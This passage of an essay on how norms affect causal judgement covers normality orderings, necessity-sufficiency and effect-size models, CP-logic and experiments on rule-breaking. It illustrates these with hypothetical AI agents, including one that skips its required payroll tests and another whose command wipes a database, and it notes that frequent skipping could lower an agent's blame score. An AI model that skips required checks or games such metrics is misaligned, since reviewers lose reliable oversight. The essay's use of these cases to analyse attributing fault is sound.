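The correction is independently justified, because a plot to kill is further from normal than a plot to deceive. But the first ranking also had reasons behind it, and its mistake was noticed because it gave the wrong verdict. Investigators can catch mistakes this way if they already know the right verdict, but not if they are relying on the model to find the cause. Halpern and Hitchcock do not expect their considerations always to single out one correct ranking, and they claim only to provide resources for criticising models. These cases do not undermine that claim. It supports a practice in which both sides state their rankings and argue about them, but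 gives much less support to a program that reports a single cause based on a ranking nobody has examined.

### Norms that already contain a verdict

A norm can enter the ranking only if the modeller can tell whether an act broke it before knowing whether the act caused the outcome. The department's policy on pens meets this requirement, since we can tell that Professor Smith broke it whether or not a shortage followed. Halpern and Hitchcock contrast it with the norm "don't cause problems", which does not. To tell whether he broke that norm, we would first have to know whether he caused the problem, which the ranking was meant to help us decide.

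Rules of this form are common, and many look harmless. A company might instruct its AI agent never to cause a loss of data. If customer records disappear, this instruction doesn't help to decide whether the cause was the agent, the engineer who handed over the password or the backup software, because we have to know the cause before we can tell whether the agent violated the instruction. An instruction to ask before deleting anything does help, because we can check the log to see whether the agent asked. An instruction to avoid actions that are likely to cause a loss of data is an intermediate case. It also mentions causing, but we can work out what an action generally tends to cause from the equations and knowledge of ordinary circumstances, without first deciding what caused this particular loss. The ranking can therefore include this instruction, provided that somebody can specify what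 probability is too high.

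## How can normality be turned into a measure of causal strength?

A normality ordering only ranks the professor above the assistant as a cause of the missing pens, whereas participants rated how much each of them was a cause. Psychologists have therefore replaced the ordering with probabilities, which they use to calculate causal strength, a numerical prediction of how much people will judge an event to be a cause.

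### Alternatives that come to mind

To judge whether the professor caused the shortage, people have to consider how else the morning might have gone, but Icard and Knobe (2016) point out in *Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity* that there are too many possibilities to check them all. They propose that people imagine a few, drawn partly at random, and judge on the basis of those. The sampling probability of an event is how likely a person is to imagine it when considering alternatives. On their account, it rises with how often such events happen and how well they conform to rules and ideals.

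A sampling probability is therefore not the same as a belief about what is likely. Someone who thinks the police almost never respect a certain right of defendants may still imagine an officer respecting it after seeing that officer violate it. Similarly, a person watching somebody struggle with a puzzle tends to think of good moves she could have made, whether or not she was likely to make them.

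The story of Mr Jones suggested that people tend to imagine what usually happens. Icard and Knobe cite similar evidence for prescriptive norms. When people are asked how a story could have gone differently, they tend to mention morally good alternatives, and they rate an alternative as more worth considering if it conforms to a norm. But participants in these tasks were asked about alternatives directly, so the results don't show what people imagine when asked about causes. Icard and Knobe present this only as initial evidence and rest their case on how well the idea predicts causal judgements.

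### A score from two checks

Suppose somebody is judging whether the professor caused the shortage. She repeatedly imagines either that he took a pen or that he did not, in proportion to the sampling probabilities. Her next step depends on which she has imagined.

- If she imagines that he did not take a pen, she checks whether his act was necessary. She keeps the other facts as they were, including the assistant's pen, and asks whether the shortage would have been avoided.
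- If she imagines that he took a pen, she checks whether his act was sufficient. She disregards what the assistant actually did, imagines the assistant's choice afresh, and asks whether the shortage would still occur.

The professor's causal strength is the proportion of checks that come out positive. After many rounds, it settles at

strength = P(act absent) × necessity + P(act present) × sufficiency

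where necessity and sufficiency are the chances of a positive result on each check. Researchers call this the necessity-sufficiency model. Somebody who imagines only a few alternatives will arrive at a rough approximation of the result.

Let p be the probability of imagining the professor taking a pen, and a the same for the assistant. The pens run out only if both take one, so the check for necessity always succeeds, and the check for sufficiency succeeds whenever the imagined assistant takes a pen. The formula becomes

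professor's strength = (1 − p) + p × a

This equals 1 − p(1 − a). The professor's strength is 1 minus the probability of imagining him with a pen and the assistant without one, the only combination that lowers his strength.

As a made-up example, if the department lets both of them take pens, we might set p and a at 0.8. Each then has a causal strength of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84. If the department forbids professors to take pens and p drops to 0.2, the professor's strength rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. The assistant's falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, although she has done nothing different and is still allowed to take pens.

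The rise in the professor's strength is called abnormal inflation, in which one of several events needed for an outcome counts as more of a cause if it was abnormal. The fall in the assistant's strength is called supersession, in which an event counts as less of a cause if another event needed for the outcome was abnormal. Supersession fits the higher rating that Sytsma and colleagues found for the assistant when professors could take pens too.

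Jonathan Kominsky and colleagues found supersession in 2015 in a game where nobody broke a rule. Alex flips a coin and rolls two dice, and he wins if the coin lands heads and the dice total more than 2. In another version, the dice have to total more than 11. He gets heads and a 12 in both versions. Participants were less inclined to say that Alex won because of the coin when the roll he needed was improbable. The known chance of a high enough roll is 35/36 in the easy version and 1/36 in the hard one, so the coin's strength is 0.99 in the first and 0.51 in the second.

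### When one act would have been enough

Kominsky and colleagues also used a story in which Suzy and Billy enter a room at the same moment and set off a motion detector. If the detector needs two people, Suzy counts as less of a cause when Billy wasn't supposed to be there, which is another case of supersession. If one person is enough, her entry always fails the check for necessity, because Billy would have triggered the detector without her, but it always passes the check for sufficiency, whatever Billy does. The causal strength of her entry is therefore just its own sampling probability.

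If Suzy is allowed in the room and Billy is not, we might set her sampling probability at 0.8 and his at 0.2. These are also their causal strengths, so Billy, who broke the rule, is now the lesser cause. This reversal is called abnormal deflation. When any one of several events would have been enough to produce the outcome, an event counts as less of a cause if it was abnormal.

Icard and Knobe built their measure to account for inflation, supersession and the absence of supersession in cases like this one. Deflation also follows from the formula. They tested for it in later work with Kominsky and report finding it for both rules and frequencies. Ozdemir and Walker, in *Does normality influence children's causal selections?*, likewise describe the reversal as people's general tendency and ask how it develops in childhood.

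Deflation makes causal strength a poor guide to fault. Suppose two AI agents each send a command that is enough on its own to wipe a database, but only one had permission. If people's judgments show deflation, they will judge the agent with permission to be the greater cause. This may describe well how people use the word "cause", but an investigator who read causal strength scores as a measure of wrongdoing would pursue the wrong agent.

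### Causal strength as a correlation

In *When do we think that X caused Y?*, Quillien (2020) considers what causal judgements might be for, and suggests that people look for causes that would lead to the outcome in a wide range of circumstances. He calls these causes portable. A lit match is one, because it would start a fire in many forests on many days, whereas oxygen is present almost everywhere and usually nothing burns.

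To find them, he borrows the idea of an effect size, which scientists use to express how much a treatment changes a result. His counterfactual effect size model works as follows:

1. Imagine the situation many times, drawing each event according to its probability and using the equations to work out the outcome.
2. In each imagined case, replace the candidate cause with a newly drawn value, and see how much the outcome changes relative to the change in the cause.
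3. Average the results and express them in standard deviations, so that they don't depend on the units of measurement.

If nothing influences both the cause and the outcome, the answer is simply the correlation between them across the imagined cases. In the pen story, the professor takes a pen with probability p and the pens run out with probability pa. The covariance of these two events is pa − p × pa, or pa(1 − p). Dividing by their standard deviations, √(p(1 − p)) and √(pa(1 − pa)), gives

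professor's strength = √[a(1 − p) / (1 − pa)]

With the same illustrative numbers, the effect size model gives each person a causal strength of 0.67 when both may take pens. When the rule forbids the professor from taking one, his strength rises to 0.87 (inflation) and the assistant's falls to 0.22 (supersession), so this model also produces both effects.

Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, changed the way in which the model draws its cases. Suppose that Alice wins a game by drawing a green ball from a box where one ball in ten is green, and a blue ball from a box where four in ten are blue. If people drew afresh from both boxes, they would most often imagine her drawing two black balls, which seems an odd alternative to what happened. Quillien and Lucas argue that people imagine possibilities that are likely but also close to the actual event.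 In their version, each event keeps its actual value with probability s, and otherwise the model draws it afresh:

sampling probability of an event that happened = s + (1 − s) × prior probability

If s is 0.5, the probability of imagining Alice's green ball is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. Quillien and Lucas use the same s for every event, and 0.73 fitted their own experiments best. With s at 0.73, our 0.8 for a permitted act rises to 0.946, and our 0.2 for a forbidden act rises to 0.784. The table gives the professor's causal strength in the pen story under each model.

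| Who may take pens | Necessity-sufficiency | Effect size (2020) | Effect size (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Only the assistant | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Only the professor | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Neither | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.66 |

The models agree on the order of the first three rows but not on what happens when both people break the rule.

The two models also give different results when one act is enough to cause the outcome. In the necessity-sufficiency model, Suzy's causal strength does not depend on whether Billy was allowed in the room. In Quillien's original model, forbidding Billy to enter raises her strength from 0.41 to 0.87, an effect he calls reverse supersession.

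Quillien tested his model on data that Adam Morris and colleagues published in 2019. In their first experiment, Joe draws a ball from each of two boxes and wins a dollar if the first is green and the second is blue. He draws both colours and wins. The proportion of winning balls in the boxes varied from 10% to 100%. Participants could see the boxes and rated how much drawing the green ball caused Joe to win. In a second experiment, either colour was enough to win. Quillien could take the probabilities from the contents of the boxes instead of inferring them from the ratings.

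When Joe needed both colours, the ratings showed inflation and supersession. One version of Quillien's model converts the two strengths into shares that add up to 1. It fitted these ratings better than every rival model, and slightly better than his plain version. When either colour was enough, the ratings showed deflation. The version with shares fitted these ratings about as well as the necessity-sufficiency model, and the plain version fitted them worse than both.

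Reverse supersession also appeared, but it was weak and came mostly from cases in which the other ball was certain to be a winning one. Kominsky and colleagues had not found it. Quillien points out that their study had less statistical power, but this explanation is not very convincing. If Alex wins with either heads or a high enough roll, Quillien's formula gives the coin a strength of 0.12 when the dice must exceed 2 and 0.97 when they must exceed 11. The 2023 version of the formula predicts a smaller rise, from 0.08 to 0.49. Kominsky and colleagues' participants were equally inclined to call the coin a cause at both thresholds, and detecting a difference as large as the predicted one should not require a very large sample.

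Quillien acknowledges that his model, like other measures of causal strength, depends little on what actually happened. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock hits it first, the model still gives Billy's throw some causal strength, because in some imagined cases it would have made the difference. The same problem arises with Backup, who stood ready to poison Victim. Quillien and Lucas treat causal strength as a way to compare events that have already qualified as causes. A definition such as Halpern and Pearl's could identify the causes, and strength would then be calculated only for those.

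Quillien and Lucas reanalysed nine earlier studies, including one that asked how much each state that Joe Biden won in 2020 had caused him to win the presidency. They found that their model fitted people's judgements well, but so did the necessity-sufficiency model and the effect size model with s set to 0, a setting that ignores what actually happened. Most earlier experiments involved only two causes, which makes the models hard to tell apart. Quillien and Lucas therefore ran four new experiments with more complicated arrangements, and report that their model fitted these best.

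### When both people break a rule

The last row of the table leads to a sharper test of the necessity-sufficiency model. In the model, forbidding the professor to take a pen adds 0.12 to his causal strength if the assistant may take one, but 0.48 if she may not. The assistant's status affects only the check for sufficiency, which people make more often when the professor's act is permitted. Forbidding her act therefore lowers his strength more when his own act is permitted, which widens the gap between his two cases. Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022), in *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, noticed that the formula always implies this pattern, and say that they had no other reason to expect it.

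Their first experiment had 1,000 participants and five stories in which the outcome required both Sam's and Brook's acts. In one story, a library has two copies of a new bestseller. Sam and Brook each take one, either by borrowing it properly or, if late fees bar them from borrowing, by slipping it into a bag. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how much Sam caused the library to run out of copies. Breaking the rule raised Sam's rating by 2.30 points if Brook had behaved properly and by 2.75 points if Brook had also broken the rule.

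The second experiment gave 3,000 participants stories about norms of proper functioning. In one, a machine buzzes if a red wire and a black wire both touch a battery, and each wire either is or isn't supposed to touch it. Being in the wrong place raised the red wire's causal rating more if the black wire was also in the wrong place. Across the stories, violating a norm raised a part's rating by 0.98 points when the other part worked as it should and by 1.55 when it did not.

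These results support the model because Gill and colleagues registered the prediction before collecting the data. However, the difference in the first experiment was fairly small (p = .019). The researchers also excluded 383 people from the first experiment and 2,060 from the second for failing a check question or sharing an internet address with another participant.

The pattern also suggests that causes do not divide a fixed amount of causation among themselves. If they did, Brook would have to lose whatever Sam gained by breaking a rule. Sam gains more when Brook has also broken a rule, so Brook should lose more in that case, but he loses less. This is a problem for the version of Quillien's model that turns strengths into shares, even though that version fitted the data on coloured balls best. It is also a reason not to present causal strengths in an accident report as percentages of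 a whole.

Gill and colleagues compared the models across 1,944 combinations of probabilities. The necessity-sufficiency model produced the observed pattern in all of them, and Quillien's original model did so in 47 per cent. When the two people had the same probabilities, Quillien's model produced either no such pattern or a negligible one. His later version with Lucas does better in our example. The effect goes in the right direction, since forbidding the professor to take a pen adds 0.19 to his causal strength if the assistant may take one and 0.26 if she may not.

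The size of the ratings is harder to explain. The published differences imply that Sam's rating was 1.87 points higher when he and Brook both broke a rule than when neither did. For two interchangeable people, the necessity-sufficiency formula allows a gap of at most a quarter of the scale, or 1.5 points if we convert strengths from 0 to 1 into ratings from 1 to 7. The effect size model does worse because it predicts a change in the wrong direction. When both people have a sampling probability of p, its formula reduces to √(p/(1 + p)), so each should count as less of a cause when both break the rule.

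For the wires and organs, the corresponding gap was only 0.06 points, close to the tie between the first and last rows in the necessity-sufficiency column. So when people misbehave, perhaps something besides imagined alternatives adds to the ratings, such as a wish to blame. Gill and colleagues point out that supporters of the effect size model could say this. Such supporters could also say that participants did not treat Sam and Brook as interchangeable.

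Gill and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the data on coloured balls but did not find it. The pattern may arise only for norms about what ought to happen, or people may reason differently when they can see the numbers. Gill and colleagues show that Halpern and Hitchcock's account could yield the pattern if it assigned possible worlds numerical degrees of normality that satisfy a certain inequality. They leave open whether there is any independent reason to think the inequality holds.

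### The catch that never happened

In the experiments so far, the abnormal act always helped to bring about the outcome. The results might therefore arise because a broken rule draws attention to the rule-breaker's act, without anyone imagining alternatives. *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention* (O'Neill, Henne and colleagues, 2025) tested a case where this explanation does not work.

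Mike accidentally knocks a bottle in a crowded bar. Jack reaches out to catch it, but Peter pushes him, and the bottle falls and spills. Philosophers call this double prevention, because Peter prevents Jack from preventing the spill. Let M, J and D be 1 if Mike knocks the bottle, Jack goes to catch it and Peter pushes Jack, and let S be 1 if the bottle spills. Then

S = M × (1 − J × (1 − D))

The spill depended on both Mike and Peter, yet people usually judge Mike to be the greater cause. Many researchers have concluded that people look for a transfer of force, which links Mike, but not Peter, to the bottle.

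If people instead imagine alternatives, they should see Peter as more of a cause when Jack could be expected to catch the bottle, because Peter's push makes a difference only in the imagined cases where Jack would have caught it. O'Neill and colleagues told some participants that Jack was a skilled juggler with the bottle in easy reach, and told others that he was slow and the bottle was hard to reach.

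The 626 participants gave ratings from 0 to 1. The average ratings were 0.69 for Mike and 0.60 for Peter when Jack was skilled, and 0.80 and 0.53 when he was slow. The gap between the two men grew from 0.09 to 0.27, and the data were 81 times as probable if the gap depended on Jack's skill as if it did not. Jack never touched the bottle, so the effect of his skill is hard to explain with a theory based only on actual contact. Of the experiments described here, this one gives the best evidence that imagined alternatives affect causal judgements.

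A second experiment used five new stories. In one, James does paperwork, which always makes him tired later in the day, and orders a coffee after lunch. A barista in a bad mood secretly gives him decaffeinated coffee, and he is tired that afternoon. Some participants were told that he drinks coffee every day, and others that he almost never does. The paper reports 2,086 participants, but it also says that 2,100 were recruited and 114 excluded, which would leave 1,986.

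Across the five stories, when the thing that could have prevented the outcome was normal, like James's daily coffee, the person who blocked it was rated 0.82 and the factor that led to the outcome, like the paperwork, was rated 0.67. When the preventer was unusual, the person who blocked it was rated 0.71 and the other factor 0.73. The shift was in the predicted direction, but the evidence for it was only moderate. The data were about 7 times as probable if the shift was real as if it was not.

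Evidence of the shift also varied by story. It was strong in three stories, including the one about coffee, moderate in one about heartworm, and weak in one about lactose. Even when the preventer was unusual, participants strongly preferred the person who blocked it in the lactose story and the other factor in a story about allergies.

### Fitted probabilities and real predictions

O'Neill and colleagues could not take the sampling probabilities from the contents of a box of coloured balls, because nobody knows how often people imagine Jack catching a bottle. They inferred the probabilities from the same ratings that the models were supposed to explain. In the first experiment, they fitted four probabilities (one for Mike, one for Peter and two for Jack) to four average ratings. A close match would have shown little, because there were as many adjustable numbers as averages.

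Each model accounted for 36 per cent of the variation in individual ratings (R² = .36). Part of the remainder is disagreement between people who read the same story and answered the same question, which a model of the average judgement could not explain. Although their overall fit was the same, the models differed in how well they predicted the effect of changing Jack's skill. In the effect size model, the fitted probabilities of Jack's attempt were 0.95 and 0.74. These give predicted ratings for Mike of about 0.74 with the skilled Jack and 0.78 with the slow one, and for Peter of 0.62 and 0.50, reasonably near the actual ratings. In the necessity-sufficiency model, the fitted probabilities were 0.96 and 0.93. These give about 0.85 for Mike and a little over 0.6 for Peter whichever Jack participants read about, so the model misses most of the change that the experiment was designed to produce.

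Another of the fitted values conflicts with the theory behind the model. The story describes Mike's accident as something that happens all the time, whereas Peter pushes Jack on purpose. Under the theory, normal events come to mind more easily, so Mike's knock should have the higher probability, but the fitted probabilities in the necessity-sufficiency model were 0.40 for Mike's knock and 0.60 for Peter's push.

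In the second experiment, O'Neill and colleagues let the probabilities differ from story to story. The models' values correlated with the average ratings at 0.84 for the necessity-sufficiency model and 0.96 for the effect size model. However, each model had at least 22 adjustable numbers with which to match 20 averages, which O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge probably inflated the fit. They wanted to find out whether the models could accommodate the differences between the stories at all. The models could, but if the only evidence of what people found normal is the judgements themselves, almost any difference between stories can be attributed to a difference in what people found normal.

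The theory did predict the direction of the effects. Gill and colleagues and O'Neill and colleagues predicted a direction in advance and were broadly right. To predict the size of an effect, a researcher would have to measure the sampling probabilities separately. For instance, they could ask one group of people which alternatives come to mind and use the answers to predict another group's causal ratings. The data on coloured balls come closest to such a test, but they concern only frequencies.

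Anyone applying these models to a new accident would have the same problem, with no ratings to fit. In the case of the deleted customer records, the loss required the engineer's password, the agent's command and the skipped backup. If company policy forbids giving agents such passwords, we might set the engineer's sampling probability at 0.2 and the other two at 0.8. The necessity-sufficiency model then gives the engineer a causal strength of 1 − 0.2 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.93, and the agent and the backup software each a strength of 1 − 0.8 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.33.

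The gap of 0.6 equals the difference between the sampling probabilities we chose. Whenever an outcome needed every one of its causes, any two of them differ in strength by the difference between their sampling probabilities. The engineer will rank first as long as handing over the password was the least normal of the three events, and the policy may be enough to establish that. But the figures 0.93 and 0.33 are no more reliable than our guess that a forbidden act has a sampling probability of 0.2.

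## Do what usually happens and what ought to happen belong on one scale?

In the case of the deleted records, the engineer's sampling probability of 0.2 came from company policy alone. But suppose that engineers at the company give agents such passwords every week. A probability based on what usually happens would then be high, while one based on what ought to happen would still be low, and the models of causal strength allow only one number for each event. Halpern and Hitchcock's normality ordering, a partial preorder on possible worlds, also combines both kinds of norm in a single ranking.

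### An agent that usually skips its check

Suppose an AI agent prepares updates to a company's payroll software. The company requires the agent to test each update before a human reviewer sees it. One day the agent skips the test, the reviewer approves the update, and the staff receive the wrong pay. This would not have happened if the agent had tested the update or the reviewer had rejected it. The reviewer is allowed to approve any update that looks sound, and approves 80% of updates whether or not the agent has tested them. The agent skips the test 90% of the time.

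In the necessity-sufficiency model, the causal strength of each act is 1 minus the probability of imagining that act without the other. Suppose the reviewer's act has a probability of 0.8. If we score the agent's skipping by its frequency, 0.9, the agent's strength is 1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.82. If we score it as a forbidden act, with an illustrative probability of 0.1, the agent's strength rises to 1 − 0.1 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.98. The reviewer's strength changes much more, falling from 1 − 0.8 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.92 to 1 − 0.8 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.28.

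| Basis for scoring the skipped test | Sampling probability of skipping | Agent's strength | Reviewer's strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Company rule | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| Halfway between them | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

On the purely statistical scale, the reviewer is the greater cause only because the agent breaks the rule so often. Frequent misconduct would count less against an agent, and a developer could improve an agent's score by having it skip more tests. The compromise in the last row makes the agent the greater cause again but doesn't remove the problem. If the agent rarely skipped the test, frequency and rule would both give about 0.1, and the reviewer's strength would be 0.28. The agent's frequent skipping more than doubles that strength, although the reviewer has done nothing different.

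### How people judge what is normal

There is nevertheless good evidence that people's sense of the normal is a compromise of this kind. Bear and Knobe, in *Normality*, asked 92 people about 20 everyday quantities. Some participants estimated the average amount, others gave the ideal amount, and the rest said what amount was normal. In 14 of the 20 cases, the normal amount fell between the average and the ideal, whereas chance would put it there about a third of the time. These are five of the results:

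| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television watched per day | 4.00 | 2.34 | 3.03 |
| Lies told per week | 24.25 | 2.75 | 8.43 |
| Percentage of students who cheat on an exam | 34.64 | 3.50 | 15.97 |
| Percentage of middle-school students bullied | 27.59 | 2.31 | 27.26 |
| Money cheated on taxes | 604.56 | 136.45 | 636.60 |

How much the ideal affects what people consider normal varies a great deal. The number of lies they consider normal is closer to the ideal than to the average, but the normal amount of bullying is close to the average, and the normal amount of tax cheating is slightly above it. When Bear and Knobe repeated the study with a larger sample, three of the six exceptions recurred. They conclude that some other factor must also affect these judgments, so their results don't give modellers a fixed weight for combining a frequency with a rule.

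One possibility they mention is that people may have the median or the most common amount in mind rather than the mean, which could explain some of the results without any role for ideals. If most people tell a few lies and a few people tell a great many, the most common number will be well below the mean.

Another of their experiments avoids this difficulty. They showed 302 people pictures of 100 "stagnars", an invented hunting tool, each with a grade for how well it worked. The researchers varied the average length and, separately, the length that earned the best grades. Participants then adjusted a picture to show either a normal stagnar or an average one. The length they chose for a normal stagnar depended on both the average and the ideal, while the length they chose for an average one did not shift towards the ideal and, if anything, moved slightly away from it. People can therefore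 separate the average from the ideal when asked for the average, even if the word "normal" leads them to combine the two.

Bear and Knobe found a similar mixture when people judged how good an example of a category something was. Participants saw a grandmother who tells stories and knits in front of her grandchildren as more prototypical than one who sometimes gets grumpy, though they rated the grumpy one as more average. None of these studies asked about causes. Knobe applies the theory to causal judgements in a lecture abstract on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, but findings about ideals may not apply to rules. A person can watch more television than is ideal without breaking a rule, and a company may forbid something without anyone having an ideal amount of it in mind.

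### When the shortcut fails

Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that people might combine the two kinds of norm because each can serve as a shortcut for the other. People are often bad at explicit statistical reasoning, so instead of tracking how often others do something, they may rely on a script for how people ought to behave. The shortcut works well enough where most people do what they should.

Halpern and Hitchcock give an example of the harm that inferring what ought to happen from what usually happens can do. Less than a hundred years ago, schools often forced left-handed pupils to write with their right hands, as if the majority's habit showed that the minority was doing something wrong. Bear and Knobe describe a similar inference in young children. When children hear that people in a group always eat orange berries, they conclude that it would be wrong for a member to eat another kind.

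The inference can also make bad conduct look acceptable. In *Caught in the normalisation trap*, published in Gulf News, Bear and Knobe warn that as President Donald Trump keeps doing things people once regarded as outlandish, those things will seem more normal and therefore less bad. Their experiments did not test this prediction, but if it is right, a program that copied people's sense of what is normal would become more lenient towards misconduct as the misconduct spread.

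In Jonathan Livengood's case of the unreliable neighbour, the world in which she waters the flowers is more normal than the actual world if we go by her duty, and less normal if we go by her record. Halpern and Hitchcock allow the two worlds to be left incomparable, but then her omission would not count as a cause at all. Nor would Professor Smith's taking a pen, since taking pens was forbidden but common. To avoid these results, the modeller has to let the duty or the policy outweigh the habit, and the finished ranking does not show that this decision was made.

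Even if "normal" is one concept, it may not fit on one scale, because a concept with a single meaning can have more than one dimension. Bebb (2021), in *A New Normal for Accounts of Causation*, criticises causal theories for relying on normality without analysing it. He argues that the word has a single meaning but calls his analysis a "dual-axis view".

### Probabilities and norms in CP-logic

Beckers and Vennekens (2015), in *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic*, object that Halpern and Hitchcock stress the difference between statistical and prescriptive norms but then use one ranking for both. Their alternative uses CP-logic, short for causal probabilistic logic, a language in which each law states a condition and the probabilities of its possible effects. The pen story needs three laws:

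Professor takes a pen: 0.7 {0.1}
Assistant takes a pen: 0.8
No pens are left if both take one

The first two laws have no condition. Beckers and Vennekens chose 0.7 and 0.8 simply because the story describes both acts as typical. The number in curly brackets is the norm, meaning the probability that the event would have if people behaved as they should. They require only that it be small, and 0.1 is our choice. The norm doesn't affect what the laws predict, so the probability of a shortage is still 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. It matters only when somebody asks about causes, and then it replaces the ordinary probability. The strength of a cause is

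P(no effect, if we remove the cause) × P(no cause)

Beckers and Vennekens count an event as a cause if this product is above zero. For the professor, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Decide which chance events to hold as they actually turned out. Beckers and Vennekens give a rule for this, and in the pen story it holds both acts fixed.
2. Intervene to remove the professor's act. The assistant still takes a pen, but one pen remains, so the probability of no shortage is 1.
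3. Replace the professor's 0.7 with the norm of 0.1. The probability that he takes no pen is then 0.9.
4. Multiply the two numbers, which gives a strength of 0.9.

No norm forbids the assistant to take a pen, so her strength is 1 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.2. Without the norm for professors, the professor's strength would be only 0.3.

In the payroll example, the same method gives the agent 0.9 and the reviewer 0.2. If we used frequencies alone, the agent would get 0.1 and the reviewer would again score higher. CP-logic has the advantage of keeping the frequency in the model after the norm is applied. The company can therefore calculate that 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of updates will go out untested, and that this would fall to 8% if the agent skipped only one test in ten. A blended score of 0.5 would give 40%, which describes neither the agent's present conduct nor the conduct the company wants.

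The formula removes the cause by an intervention, even though the result may violate the laws. Beckers and Vennekens defend this with an abstract example, which can be illustrated as follows. A hospital's mains power fails with probability 0.1. Whenever it fails, a generator starts, and the lights stay on if either the mains or the generator is working. One night the mains fails, the generator starts and the lights stay on.

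The generator kept the lights on. But under these laws it is idle only when the mains is working, so the lights are never out while it is idle. Under a definition that accepts only lawful alternatives, the generator would therefore not be a cause. Beckers and Vennekens instead switch the generator off while leaving the mains broken. The lights then go out with probability 1, and since the generator is normally idle with probability 0.9, its strength as a cause is 0.9. Halpern and Hitchcock's definition has trouble with this case because a generator that fails to start in a power cut is less normal than one that starts.

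The intervention therefore lets us credit something for working properly, but only in some cases. Suppose a nurse must give a patient medicine every day. If we treat this as a strict norm, with a probability of 1, then the probability that she doesn't give it is 0, and the strength of her act as a cause of his recovery is also 0.

Beckers and Vennekens also want numbers because, with only a ranking, one can overlook many alternatives that are unlikely individually but likely together. In a contest, for example, you win a car if a ten-sided die lands on 1. Otherwise you throw it 100 more times and win only if it never lands on 1. Your first throw is a 1. That throw obviously won you the car, since you would almost certainly have lost without it. But each later throw would probably not be a 1, so the only alternative that Halpern and Hitchcock's test would accept is the one in which none of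 the 100 throws is a 1, and you win anyway. Beckers and Vennekens add up the probabilities of all the ways of losing, which gives the first throw a strength of about 0.9.

Their formula doesn't reproduce supersession in human judgement. Participants rated the assistant as more of a cause when the professor had permission to take pens, but the formula gives her a strength of 0.2 whether or not professors have permission. It also ignores how often somebody does a forbidden thing, because the norm replaces the frequency.

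### Experiments on habits and rules

Sytsma and colleagues distinguish two kinds of statistical norm: what an agent usually does, and what a population usually does. They argue that causal judgements about people are close to judgements of responsibility, and that a habit need not make someone less of a cause. In their experiments with the pen story, they also varied how often each person took pens. People judged an agent to be more of a cause if he often took pens than if he took them only once, even when no policy forbade it.

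Kirfel and Lagnado (2017), in *Oops, I did it again*, point out that using the pens to test this has a problem, because someone who often takes pens uses up more of the supply, so the habit itself contributes to the shortage. The researchers replaced the pens with an office printer that crashes only when it receives two jobs at once. Two colleagues print at the same time on a Monday, and the printer crashes. The researchers varied whether one colleague had printed regularly during the previous week and whether company policy allowed that person to print on Mondays.

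The 81 participants in the analysis rated the first colleague's contribution from 0 to 10. The average was 6.35 when printing on Monday broke the policy and 4.53 when it did not, which is the familiar norm effect. But the average was also higher for a colleague who printed regularly (6.06) than for one who printed only once (4.80). Among those who broke the policy, regular printers averaged 7.09 and one-off printers averaged 5.62.

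Neither kind of scale predicts this difference. If people put frequency and obligation on one scale, regular printing should seem more normal, and the regular offender should be judged less of a cause. If the rule replaces the frequency, as in CP-logic, the two offenders should get the same score. At least in this experiment, breaking the rule regularly did not make an offender seem less of a cause.

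Kirfel and Lagnado also varied whether the company announced its policy at the start of the week or on the Thursday, just before the crash. The timing made no detectable difference. Someone who had printed with permission for most of the week and then broke a new rule was rated about the same as someone who had broken the rule from the start. So the higher ratings may reflect the habit of printing rather than the number of violations.

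Kirfel and Lagnado acknowledge that participants may have thought regular printing gradually damaged the printer. Each participant also read all eight versions of the story, which may have drawn their attention to the differences between them.

Other experiments on people who act together found the opposite effect of frequency. According to *Causal judgments about atypical actions are influenced by agents' epistemic states* (2021), when an outcome needs two people's actions, people judge the one who acted atypically to be more of a cause. *I know what you did last summer (and how often)* suggests an explanation. Its participants rated the atypical agent as more of a cause, but they also assumed that this agent knew more about what the others usually did. For example, someone who hardly ever prints may know that a colleague prints every Monday, and could therefore have foreseen the crash.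 Frequency might then affect causal judgements because people infer from it what an agent knew, rather than because it makes some alternatives easier to imagine.

These studies don't settle whether a habit makes someone more or less of a cause, or which explanation is right in either case. The printer experiment varied only one person's conduct, so it doesn't show how people would judge a violation that everybody in the office commits, which is where people are most likely to stop treating the rule as binding. One agent's habit is especially hard to distinguish from a population's when the agents are AI systems, because a company may run many copies of the same system. If every copy skips the test 90% of the time, that figure describes both the habit of the agent under investigation and the usual practice of its peers.

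## Is the effect of norms on causal judgement a bias that algorithms should leave out?

Experiments on habits have had conflicting results, but studies have repeatedly found that people rate someone as more of a cause if that person broke a rule. A program meant to name causes as people do would have to include this effect. Whether including it is wise depends partly on what produces it, and researchers have four main explanations.

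### Four explanations

*Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* (Güver and Kneer, 2025) uses a pair of cases to introduce the rival accounts of the effect of norms on causal judgement. In both, a man is rollerblading on a footpath behind a pedestrian. A cat jumps out of the brush, the frightened pedestrian steps into the man's path, and the two collide. When asked what caused the accident, most people name the cat, but if a rule forbids rollerblading on the footpath, most name the man.

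The psychologist Mark Alicke regards the effect as a bias. He thinks that "cause" only describes what brought something about, but that when people disapprove of somebody, they want to blame him and exaggerate his part in the outcome to justify it. If he is right, anything that makes a person look bad could raise his causal rating, even if it is irrelevant. In 1992 Alicke asked participants about a driver who speeds home and collides with another car. They rated the driver as more of a cause if he was hurrying to hide cocaine from his parents than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present for them.

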